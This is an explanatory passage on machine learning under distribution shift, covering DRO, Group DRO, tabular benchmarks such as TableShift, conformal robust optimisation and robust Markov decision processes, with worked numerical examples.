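Namkoong's talk slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, set out a remedy for each part. For the first increase, the builder can give more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones. For the second, the builder has to collect fresh data or record additional facts about each case. For the third, the remedy is to label examples of the new kind.

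The classifier in the first step doesn't use repayment outcomes, so the bank can run it as soon as the new applications arrive. If it can't distinguish the new applications from the old ones, the mix of recorded facts has not changed. Detecting a change in the link between those facts and repayment requires repayment records, which arrive months or years later.

The link between inputs and outcome can also appear to change because the data omit a variable that affects the outcome. Namkoong describes an income model trained in California and used in Puerto Rico, where income seemed to depend on the inputs differently. The model did not use the language a person speaks, which affects income and differs between the two places. Adding language to the data improved the predictions in Puerto Rico, so the apparent change in the link was partly a difference in the languages people speak.

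The same reweighting can show where the link has changed most. The builder fits one model to each population, compares the models' predictions on the shared population, and trains a small decision tree to predict where they disagree. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) applies this method to predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people in business and education jobs as a group for whom the two models disagreed. A builder who can collect only a few new labels could start with that group.

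### How often the link changes

Liu and colleagues also measured which kind of shift is more common in practice. They used five datasets, three drawn from the US Census and two on road accidents and taxi trips. They trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings, in one place or year and tested them in another. The table shows seven of their comparisons. "Drop" is the accuracy lost by the best-tuned XGBoost model, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. (The final column matters later in the section.)

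| Task | Change | Drop, in points | Share of the drop due to a changed link | How well accuracy before explains accuracy after (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
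| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose these seven to cover a range of changed links, so they are not a random sample. Their wider count, of 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, is more informative. A changed link, rather than X-shift, accounted for most of the fall in about 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its results section.

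They suspect that missing variables explain much of this, as with language in Puerto Rico. Missing variables would also explain why photographs behave differently. A person labels a photograph by looking at it, so the image contains nearly everything that determines the label, whereas a loan application leaves out much of what determines whether someone repays.

The result applies mainly when a model is moved from one place to another. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group in each of five older datasets and tested it on the smallest, it did nearly as well as a model trained on the smallest group. Researchers often use these datasets to test robust methods, but such tests provide little evidence of how well a method works when the link between inputs and outcomes changes.

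### DRO and the size of its radius

The uncertainty set in DRO often contains every population within a chosen distance of the training data, which gives the objective

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{P:\ d(P,\hat P_n)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

$\hat P_n$ puts equal weight on each of the $n$ training examples. The radius $r$ limits how far the imagined population can be from $\hat P_n$, and setting $r=0$ gives standard training.

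The choice of distance $d$ determines how the imagined population may differ from the training data. With some distances, such as the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences, only the weights on existing examples can change, so the inner maximum puts more weight on those with the highest loss. CVaR, a related version, averages the loss over a fixed share of examples with the highest loss, such as the worst tenth. The Wasserstein distance lets the examples move and measures the average distance they travel. A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows every example to move by 0.1, or one in ten to move by 1.

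An August 2026 paper by Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, shows how the radius affects the loss after a shift. Let $P_S$ be the distribution behind the training data and $P_T$ the one the system meets in use. With high probability, the loss of the DRO decision under $P_T$ exceeds the lowest loss achievable there by at most

$$\underbrace{L\cdot\min_{P\in\mathcal{B}(P_S,r)} d_W(P,P_T)}_{\text{sensitivity to the shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Lambda_r(P_S,x_S)}_{\text{penalty}} \;+\; (J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{estimation error}.$$

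The ball $\mathcal{B}(P_S,r)$ contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance $r$ of $P_S$. The constant $L$ is the most that the loss of any available decision can change when a case moves by one unit. The first term measures how much of the shift lies outside the radius. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is how much the loss of $x_S$, the best decision for the training distribution, can rise within the radius. $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest achievable losses before and after the shift. Their difference does not depend on $r$, and neither does the estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

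Standard training has the same bound with $r=0$, so the first term is $L$ times the whole distance and the penalty is zero. In a hypothetical example, $L$ is 10, the true shift has size 0.3, and the worst-case loss of $x_S$ rises by 4 for each unit of radius.

| Radius | Sensitivity to the shift | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
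| 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The sum is lowest when the radius equals the size of the shift, and not only in this example. Up to that point, the penalty can't rise faster than the first term falls, because $L$ is the steepest possible rate. Past it, the first term is zero and a larger radius only adds to the penalty. In the table, a radius two and a half times too large eliminates the method's entire gain.

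The bound gives weaker support for choosing DRO over standard training. With unlimited data, standard training picks $x_S$. If the new distribution lies within the radius, the loss of $x_S$ rises by at most $\Lambda_r$, by the definition of $\Lambda_r$, so standard training satisfies the same bound as DRO. The published bound for standard training is larger only because it uses $L$, the sensitivity of the most fragile decision available, when the sensitivity of $x_S$ would suffice. In Li and colleagues' worked example, for any radius below 1, DRO chooses the same decision as standard training and so has the same loss, and its bound is never lower than the one for standard training.

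The advice on the radius is still worth following, but it conflicts with an older rule. According to Li and colleagues, earlier theory set the radius in proportion to $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. This radius shrinks towards zero as data accumulate because it is meant to guard against sampling error. The shift caused by a recession, however, does not shrink when a bank has more records from before it. A builder who wants protection against a shift needs a radius based on how far the population is likely to move, perhaps judged from how far it moved between past years. With many features, that distance is hard to estimate from samples.

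Li and colleagues' analysis favours distributionally robust optimization (DRO) when the builder knows the likely size of the shift but not its direction. It can favour robust satisficing when the builder knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. In robust satisficing, the builder sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, which limits the size of shift considered in DRO. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

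### Why the uncertainty set often matters less than the model

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study of changed links, used real data to compare 60,000 configurations of DRO and of methods for unbalanced data. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and their results varied considerably with the type of shift. The type of underlying model and its tuning affected the results more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

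Namkoong's slides give more detail on the same project's analysis of 10,000 DRO models. Tree-based models outperformed linear models and neural networks by a margin far larger than any effect of the uncertainty set. The effect of the set was also inconsistent between predicting income and predicting health insurance cover. DRO was unreliable on accuracy in the worst state, the measure it should be best at.

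One explanation, given in the slides, is that the worst-case population DRO constructed from Californian data did not match any real target state. When the researchers trained tree-based models on such a population, accuracy in the worst of 50 states rose on the insurance task, but accuracy across the states fell sharply, mostly in states that had not needed the protection.

A narrower uncertainty set can better match the changes that actually occur in the data. Liu (2025), in *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts*, tested a network that predicts income and found it unusually sensitive to one racial category. Adversarial training that altered only this feature clearly raised accuracy for the worst-off racial group. The same slides show that adversarial training over all features did not make a model stable when the mix of subgroups changed, and a method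 designed for changes in the mix did not make it stable against corrupted inputs. Namkoong found that restricting DRO to selected variables helped or hurt depending heavily on the choice of variables. Choosing them well requires the diagnosis described earlier, which needs some data from the new population.

### Group DRO

If the builder can name the groups whose shares may change, the uncertainty set can consist of those groups and needs no radius. Group DRO minimises the average loss on whichever group does worst:

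$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the group of case $i$ and $n_g$ the size of group $g$. This prepares for every possible mix of the groups, because the average over a mix can never be worse than its worst group. During training, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss.

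Group DRO can fail in large neural networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such a network can fit its training data perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the one with poor accuracy on new cases, so minimising the largest group loss has almost no further effect on training. They found that Group DRO needs regularisation, meaning a limit on how closely the network fits the training data.

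Group DRO can lower accuracy on the majority group while raising it on the minority group. In an invented example, standard training gives 97% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority, while Group DRO gives 92% and 85%.

| Minority share of cases | Average accuracy, standard training | Average accuracy, Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.15% | 91.65% | −3.5 |
| 10% | 93.3% | 91.3% | −2.0 |
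| 16.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 0 |
| 30% | 85.9% | 89.9% | +4.0 |
| 50% | 78.5% | 88.5% | +10.0 |

When the minority makes up 5% of cases, the robust model's average accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Once the minority exceeds one sixth of cases, the robust model has the higher average accuracy. This break-even share is the majority's loss in accuracy divided by the sum of that loss and the minority's gain, here $5/(5+25)$. A builder can compute it from each model's accuracy on the two groups and then judge whether the minority could plausibly grow that large.

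The last row also shows how published results can hide a loss of accuracy on ordinary cases. Many papers report mean group accuracy, which gives every group equal weight, however rare it is. Group DRO gains 10 points on that measure in the example, even though it is less accurate on ordinary cases.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables that takes labelled examples as input and predicts new cases from them. TabPFN does well on average, but its predictions depend on which examples are plentiful. In a simulation where two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, its worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

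They then adapted TabPFN with Group DRO, changing only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. These parameters control how much attention the model gives each labelled example when it predicts the outcome of a new case. For a typical minority case in the simulation, the adaptation raised the share of attention on examples from its own group from 23% to 56%. The method needs no group labels because it estimates the groups by clustering the training cases within each outcome.

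For evaluation, Kim and colleagues paired each of several yes-or-no attributes with the outcome, giving four groups per attribute. The table shows mean group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Data | TabPFN | TabPFN with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 75.33 / 49.17 | 79.64 / 67.90 |
| Bank (marketing) | 73.07 / 42.96 | 85.01 / 80.14 |
| Default (credit cards) | 64.77 / 31.09 | 69.42 / 60.37 |
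| Shoppers (online purchases) | 79.59 / 58.29 | 85.79 / 81.66 |
| Taxi | 76.01 / 58.19 | 76.69 / 72.79 |
| Average of these five | 73.75 / 47.94 | 79.31 / 72.57 |
| US income, average of three states | 79.64 / 66.80 | 79.21 / 71.06 |
| US income, Massachusetts alone | 83.01 / 77.02 | 79.96 / 70.93 |
| US income, trained in one state and tested in another | 78.15 / 64.17 | 78.54 / 68.32 |

On the first five datasets, worst-group accuracy rises by almost 25 points. The objective is responsible for this, since ordinary fine-tuning left worst-group accuracy at 48.00%. Mean group accuracy also rises, but it weights every group equally, so accuracy on the natural mix of groups could still have fallen. On the credit-card data, people who defaulted make up two of the four groups and so get half the weight, far more than their share of most lenders' customers. A lender would need accuracy on the natural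 mix to work out how much accuracy robustness sacrifices, but Kim and colleagues' main results do not include it.

The gain on US income data is only about 4 points, and in Massachusetts both figures fell. TabPFN's worst-group accuracy there was already 77%, which left less room for improvement, and the estimated groups may not have matched the real ones. Relying on estimated groups can cause problems in other methods too. GEORGE, an older method that also clusters cases and then applies Group DRO, had 52.82% worst-group accuracy on the taxi data, compared with 57.57% for plain XGBoost.

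### Where standard training keeps up

Group DRO does well in these tests partly because they change the shares of the groups, which is exactly what it prepares for. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents a public benchmark with broader changes. It contains 15 prediction tasks in finance, health, education and public policy, each with a built-in difference between training and test cases. For example, hospital models are tested on patients with a different type of insurance, and a home-equity loan model is tested on borrowers from a different risk level. Accuracy drops between training and test conditions by 1.25 points on the mildest task, 22.58 on the loan task, and 34.49 on the most severe, which predicts whether pupils at other schools will answer their next question correctly.

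Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, with 100 tuning attempts each. No method consistently beat XGBoost and two similar tree-based methods, LightGBM and CatBoost. Several robust methods narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after the shift by lowering accuracy before the shift, without raising accuracy after it.

The gap between a model's accuracy before and after a shift in the data is a poor measure of robustness. For example, a standard model might fall from 90% to 80% accuracy while a robust model falls from 84% to 79%. The robust model's gap is half as large, 5 points instead of 10, but it is less accurate both before and after the shift. Comparing the models' accuracy after the shift avoids this mistake.

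The comparison is a little unfair to DRO, because Gardner and colleagues built the DRO models on plain neural networks and compared them with tree-based models, which tend to suit tabular data better. They also combined robust objectives with stronger networks in a small exploratory test, and the overall result didn't change. Tuning may also have put DRO at a disadvantage, since they chose every model's settings by accuracy on data from before the shift, which favours settings that give little protection against it. In practice, though, people building models usually have only pre-shift data to tune on.

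Later work reports similar results. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested the idea that a model should use only the facts that cause the outcome, since causes should still predict it when circumstances change. On the tabular datasets it examined, causal methods did not improve accuracy in new settings. *When Shift Happens* (2026) reports that standard training can match or beat specialised methods, and that using all available facts, including those that don't cause the outcome, improves results after a shift. It attributes this to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the facts and the outcome. The recorded non-causal facts probably carry some information about these factors. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) notes that DRO and similar methods have not worked on real tabular shifts,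 and instead adapts the model with labelled cases from the new population.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary in *Information Systems Research*, still recommends DRO when the builder has no data from the new population, which makes adapting to it impossible. Its example is predicting which customers will leave. But without any information about the shift, the builder has to guess the radius, and the tests above give little reason to expect a good guess.

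Standard training fails badly where a known group is scarce in the training data and will matter more in use, as in the simulation with TabPFN. The scarcity can also worsen over time. Namkoong recounts work on a text-completion service, where poor performance for a minority of users can drive them away, leaving even fewer of them in the next round of training data. In that study, DRO kept performance more even over time and stopped the minority's share from collapsing. He thinks DRO is useful in practice in cases like this, where the builder can describe the shift in a few words, such as a change in the share of each demographic group.

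### Whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

A builder could ignore the shift when choosing between models if the models that were more accurate before it were always more accurate after it. TableShift seems to support that condition. Across its 15 tasks and 19 methods, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that improving accuracy before a shift is likely to improve accuracy after it.

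The figure, however, mixes comparisons between tasks with comparisons between models on the same task. Easy tasks tend to have high accuracy both before and after the shift, whatever the model, but a builder wants to rank models on one task. Liu and colleagues measured this directly, and the last column of the table of seven comparisons gives their R² values. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that accuracy before it explains. Where the mix of cases changed, R² was 0.75 and 0.84, so the better model before the shift was usually the better one after it. Where the link changed, R² was between 0.04 and 0.51. For road accidents, a model's accuracy in California gave almost no indication of its accuracy in Oregon.

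The two benchmarks also gave different results about why accuracy drops. Gardner and colleagues found that the drop was correlated with the change in the overall share of each outcome (about 0.7) and had no clear relation to changes in the link between facts and outcome. Accuracy before the shift and the change in outcome shares together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it, but this is of limited use for prediction because the builder learns the new outcome shares only after deployment. The benchmarks' results are partly compatible, because a changed link usually changes the outcome shares as well.

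A small set of labelled cases from the new population avoids most of these difficulties. Liu and colleagues found that even a little of this data helps a great deal in choosing between models, and they argue that collecting better data deserves more attention relative to developing new algorithms. By a standard calculation, 250 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop like the 21.6 points between California and Oregon, but not to distinguish two models that differ by a point or two.

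## Choosing robust actions from uncertain predictions, once or over many steps

When a system acts on a prediction, errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. A shop may lose more money by ordering ten units too few than by ordering ten too many. Engineers can therefore make a system more robust by changing how it chooses actions, without changing its predictions.

### Predict-then-optimise

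In the usual design, a model predicts an unknown quantity, and an optimisation program then picks the action that would be best if the prediction were exactly right. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) describe this design, known as predict-then-optimise, in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*. The design suits companies in which one team forecasts and another plans, because either team can replace its part without touching the other's. Its weakness is that planners can't tell from a single forecast figure how wrong it might be.

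In an invented example, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Each unit of shortage costs €3 and each unsold unit costs €1. The forecast is that demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, so the best single figure is 100. Ordering 100 costs €20 on average. The average cost of any order $q$ between 80 and 120 is

$$C(q) = \frac{(q-80)^2 + 3(120-q)^2}{80},$$

which is lowest at $q = 110$, where it is €15. A shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, so the shop should keep ordering until the chance of running short is only one in four.

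### Training on decision cost instead of prediction error

A forecasting model trained to minimise squared error will output 100 in this example, because the mean has the smallest squared error. If the engineers instead trained the model to minimise the cost of the resulting order, an approach called decision-focused learning, it would output 110, which is a worse forecast but leads to a better order.

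Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, study it for problems where the total cost is a sum of unknown costs $c$ multiplied by the amounts $x$ that the decision uses, as when choosing a delivery route. The training loss is the regret

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^{\top}x^*(\hat c) - c^{\top}x^*(c),$$

where $x^*(\hat c)$ is the best decision for the predicted costs and $x^*(c)$ the best decision for the true ones.

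This loss is hard to train on. Suppose a model predicts 30 minutes for one route and 32 for another. Changing the first prediction to 31 leaves the choice of route, and therefore the regret, unchanged. At 33 the choice flips and the regret jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so practical methods replace it with an approximation.

Training a model to minimize regret can also make it overfit. Suppose three routes each average 30 minutes. One always takes 30, and each of the others takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, independently of the other. The steady route is the fastest only when both of the others take 40 minutes, which happens a quarter of the time. Training on past days therefore concentrates on the two variable routes and can leave the prediction for the steady one inaccurate.

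Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that reduce this problem by replacing the observed cost with a steadier estimate, such as an average over similar past cases, or by computing the best decision in a way that allows for error in the estimate. In tests on three problems with two leading training methods, these losses generally lowered regret on new cases without adding computation per pass through the data. Here, robustness to noise in the training data usually improved ordinary performance.

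### The robust order and its price

An order of 110 is the best choice if the forecast is right, but a storm or a rival's closure could push demand outside the forecast range. Suppose the shop wants to limit its worst-case cost for any demand from 50 to 150. The largest surplus cost of an order $q$ is $q - 50$, and the largest shortage cost is $3(150 - q)$. Raising the order increases the first and reduces the second, so the worst-case cost is smallest where they are equal, at $q = 125$.

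Ordering 125 costs at most €75, while ordering 110 can cost €120. Under the ordinary forecast, however, ordering 125 costs €25 on average and ordering 110 costs €15. This difference of €10 per order is the price of robustness, meaning the ordinary performance given up for protection.

A narrower protected range changes both the price and the benefit:

| Protected range | Robust order | Average cost under the forecast | Price of robustness | Worst cost in the range, robust order | Worst cost in the range, order of 110 |
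|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 110 | €15.00 | €0 | €30 | €30 |
| 70 to 130 | 115 | €16.25 | €1.25 | €45 | €60 |
| 60 to 140 | 120 | €20.00 | €5.00 | €60 | €90 |
| 50 to 150 | 125 | €25.00 | €10.00 | €75 | €120 |

Widening the protected range beyond the forecast, to demand from 70 to 130, costs only €1.25 on average and improves the worst case by €15. For orders up to 120, this average cost grows with the square of the order's distance from 110. Beyond 120, the shop never runs short under the ordinary forecast, so every additional unit goes unsold.

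A range can also be too narrow. With a range of 90 to 110, the worst-case rule gives an order of 105, which again costs €16.25 on average. If the range shrinks to just 100, the rule gives the predict-then-optimise order, which costs €20. The worst-case rule uses only the ends of the range, not how likely each demand is, so it gives the order with the lowest average cost only for certain ranges.

### Setting the range from past forecast errors

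The shop could choose a range by guesswork, but past forecast errors give it better information. Conformal prediction turns them into a range with a guaranteed hit rate, whatever model produced the forecast. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, describe the common version:

1. Train the forecasting model on one part of the data.
2. On $n$ other cases, compute a score that measures how far the true value was from the forecast, such as the size of the error.
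3. Choose the acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and take the score ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the smallest.
4. For a new case, include every value whose score is no larger than that one.

With 99 past cases and a miss rate of 10%, the shop takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 30 units, the range around a forecast of 100 is 70 to 130, and the robust order is 115.

The range is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time if new cases are exchangeable with past ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this condition. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the range could be right 98% of the time on weekdays and 70% at weekends.

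*Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (Patel and Tewari, 2026) bounds how conservative the robust decision can be. Let $L$ be the most that the cost can change when the unknown quantity changes by one unit. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the worst-case cost of the robust decision exceeds the cost of a decision made with perfect foresight by at most $L$ times the width of the range. For the range of 70 to 130, $L$ is 3 and the width is 60, so the bound is €180. The actual difference is €45, so the bound is loose here, but it shrinks when a more accurate forecast narrows the range.

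The plain worst-case rule ignores everything outside the range, although the true value will sometimes fall there. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out the best action for someone who cares about expected loss and knows only that the set $S$ contains the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The worst expected loss of an action $a$ is

$$L_S(a;\alpha) = \ell^{\text{in}}_S(a) + \alpha\,\big(\ell^{\text{out}}_S(a) - \ell^{\text{in}}_S(a)\big)_+ ,$$

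where $\ell^{\text{in}}$ and $\ell^{\text{out}}$ are the largest losses inside and outside the set, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero.

Suppose the shop knows that demand falls between 80 and 120 at least 90% of the time and could otherwise be anywhere from 50 to 150. Ordering 110 then has a worst-case expected cost of 30 + 0.1 × (120 − 30) = €39, and ordering 125 has one of 45 + 0.1 × (75 − 45) = €48. The shop should order 110, and it pays nothing extra for robustness. If the range of 80 to 120 were right only 70% of the time, ordering 110 would cost €57 and ordering 125 would cost €54, so the shop should order 125. The two costs are equal when the range is right 75% of the time. Protecting fully against 50 to 150 therefore wastes money if the shop has good reason to think that extreme demand is rare.

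Wang and Dobriban also design the sets to lower this worst expected loss. In tests on medical diagnosis and safety-critical decisions, their method made fewer critical mistakes than rules that consider only the outcomes inside the set, especially where mistakes on outcomes outside the set caused large losses.

With several unknown quantities, the shape of the set matters as well as its size. If a shop that sells umbrellas and sunscreen set a separate range for each product, the combined set would include a day when both sell out, which may never have happened. Chen, Zhou and Zhu let a program adjust the shape so that the set extends less in the directions where losses are high, while its hit rate stays the same. They then recompute the set's size on fresh data, because reusing the data the shape was fitted to would make the set too small.

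### Limiting how many things go wrong at once

A decision with many uncertain figures raises a different problem. If each figure has its own range, the worst case has every one of them at its bad end simultaneously, which is usually very unlikely. Soyster's 1973 method protected against exactly that case. The method that Bertsimas and Sim published in 2004 instead sets a budget $\Gamma$, the number of figures that may take their worst value at once. If figure $j$ has expected value $\hat c_j$ and can differ from it by up to $d_j$, the planned cost of a decision $x$ with non-negative amounts $x_j$ is

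$$\sum_j \hat c_j x_j \;+\; \max_{|J| \le \Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in J} d_j x_j .$$

The second sum adds the $\Gamma$ largest possible overruns. A budget of zero gives the nominal decision, and a budget equal to the number of figures gives Soyster's decision. A linear program remains linear after the budget is added, so it stays easy to solve.

Suppose a firm can buy parts from ten small suppliers, each expected to charge €100 but possibly €30 more or less, or from one large supplier expected to charge €1,020 but possibly €150 more or less.

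| Budget | Planned cost, ten small suppliers | Planned cost, one large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,000 | €1,020 |
| 1 | €1,030 | €1,170 |
| 5 | €1,150 | €1,170 |
| 6 | €1,180 | €1,170 |
| 10 | €1,300 | €1,170 |

Under full protection, the firm chooses the large supplier, which costs €20 more in ordinary times. With a budget of five or less, it stays with the small suppliers and pays nothing for robustness, because it has judged six simultaneous overruns too unlikely to plan for.

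Bertsimas and Sim also proved that if the $n$ errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability that the real total exceeds the planned one is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$ with a budget of $\Gamma$. Keeping this bound at 1% takes a budget of about 9.6 with ten figures, 30.3 with a hundred and 96 with a thousand, so the method is most useful for decisions with many uncertain parts. It is much less safe when the errors have a common cause. For example, a rise in the price of steel could push up all ten suppliers' prices together, and a budget of five would then underestimate the cost.

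### Fixing an acceptable cost instead of a range

A manager may find it easier to name an acceptable cost than a range of demand. Robust satisficing starts from that figure, $\tau$, and looks for the decision whose cost rises above it most slowly as the forecast error grows. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the program finds the decision $x$ with the smallest $k$ such that

$$a(x,d) - \tau \;\le\; k\, s(d,\hat d) \quad \text{for every possible } d,$$

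where $a(x,d)$ is the cost, $\hat d$ the forecast and $s$ the conformal score, here the size of the error. They call $k$ the fragility of the decision.

The shop's forecast is 100, and demand can be anything from 50 to 150. If demand is 100, the cost must not exceed $\tau$.

| Acceptable cost | Order | Fragility (most that the cost can exceed the target, per unit of forecast error) |
|---|---|---|
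| €10 | 110 | €2.20 |
| €15 | 115 | €1.80 |
| €20 | 120 | €1.40 |
| €25 | 125 | €1.00 |

A manager who accepts a higher cost on normal days gets an order that holds up better when the forecast is wrong. The orders are the same as in the earlier table. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same set of decisions if the cost meets standard convexity and duality conditions and the uncertainty affects only the cost. Each hit rate then corresponds to an acceptable cost.

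The same analysis shows that raising the hit rate becomes disproportionately expensive when it is already very high. In the stocking example, each additional unit of forecast error that the range allows for adds €1.50 to the worst-case cost of the robust order. If 2% of past errors fall within each one-unit step around the current limit, raising the hit rate by one percentage point widens the range by half a unit on each side and adds €0.75. Among rare, large errors, where only 0.2% of past errors fall within each step, the same increase in the hit rate adds €7.50.

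Zhao and colleagues tested the conformal approach on a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit. It achieved 23.2% to 97.7% more value than two other robust methods, which build their uncertainty sets from similar past cases, and almost as much as plain predict-then-optimise. In a second test, on inventory at an online grocer, improving the forecast was the first priority. Adjusting the width of the range to each product's estimated error sometimes made decisions worse, because the error estimates were noisy.

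### Decisions in sequence

A robot controller makes a long series of decisions, and each action affects the situation it faces next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a table $P$ of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state for each state and action. The return of a policy is often the discounted sum of rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

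In a robust MDP the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the aim is the policy with the best return under the worst table in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

For arbitrary sets this is very hard to solve. Most methods assume rectangularity, which means that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. The program can then find the worst case one step at a time:

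$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

$V(s)$ is the worst-case return from state $s$. This formulation is convenient but pessimistic, because its worst case again has everything going wrong together. Grand-Clément also covers less pessimistic sets, including "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many transitions can deviate, much as the Bertsimas–Sim budget does for a single decision.

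### How much return robustness can cost

In an invented example, a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 per step at full speed and 0.9 at low speed. It never falls at low speed, but at full speed it has a 2% chance of falling at each step. A fallen robot earns nothing and has a 25% chance of getting up at each step, so a fall lasts four steps on average. At full speed the robot is upright 0.25/(0.25 + 0.02) = 92.6% of the time, so its average reward is 0.926 per step, and full speed is a better policy than low speed, which averages 0.9.

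The simulator may understate the risk, though. If the real probability of a fall could be as high as 12%, the worst-case average reward at full speed is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12) = 0.676. The robust policy is low speed, which earns 0.9 either way. It gives up 0.026 per step if the simulator is right and gains 0.224 per step in the worst case. If the engineers knew the probability of a fall was below 2.8%, full speed would remain the best choice, and the robust policy would give up no reward.

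Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general limit on such losses. They measure uncertainty by total variation distance, the amount of probability that can move from some next states to others. The limit is $\sigma$, which is 0.1 for the robot. Let $\rho^*$ be the best average reward in the nominal environment and $\rho^{*,\sigma}$ the best worst-case average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1,

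$$\rho^* - \sigma H_0 \;\le\; \rho^{*,\sigma} \;\le\; \rho^* .$$

$H_0$ is the nominal bias span, the difference in total future reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst, or 1 if that difference is smaller than 1. For the robot, $H_0$ is the reward lost by a fall, which is four steps at 0.926 each, or 3.70.

The bound holds because, at each step, the uncertainty can move at most a share $\sigma$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst, which lowers the value by at most $H_0$. For the robot, the robust optimum is at most 0.37 below 0.926, and the actual difference is 0.026.

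The inequality also implies that a robust policy gives up at most $\sigma H_0$ of reward in the nominal environment, because it does at least as well there as in its worst case. Yang, Chen and Chi show that some nominally optimal policy has a worst-case reward within $\sigma H_0$ of the best achievable, so robust training can improve on it by at most that much.

When recovery is slow, the bound is uninformative. If the robot took 100 steps to get up, $H_0$ would be 90 and the bound would allow a loss of 9 per step, although the robot can earn at most 1. The theorem also assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single set of states wherever it starts, so it doesn't cover systems with several dead ends.

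### Extra training samples

Robustness can also change how much data a system needs to learn a good policy. Researchers sometimes call this a price too, but it is separate from the loss in return. A robot maker pays for simulator runs once but loses return on every step the robot takes.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two kinds of learning when a simulator provides the samples. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$, standard learning needs on the order of

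$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. If total variation distance defines the uncertainty set, robust learning never needs more than this. Once $\sigma$ is larger than $1-\gamma$, it needs fewer, by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, that is about 20 times fewer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

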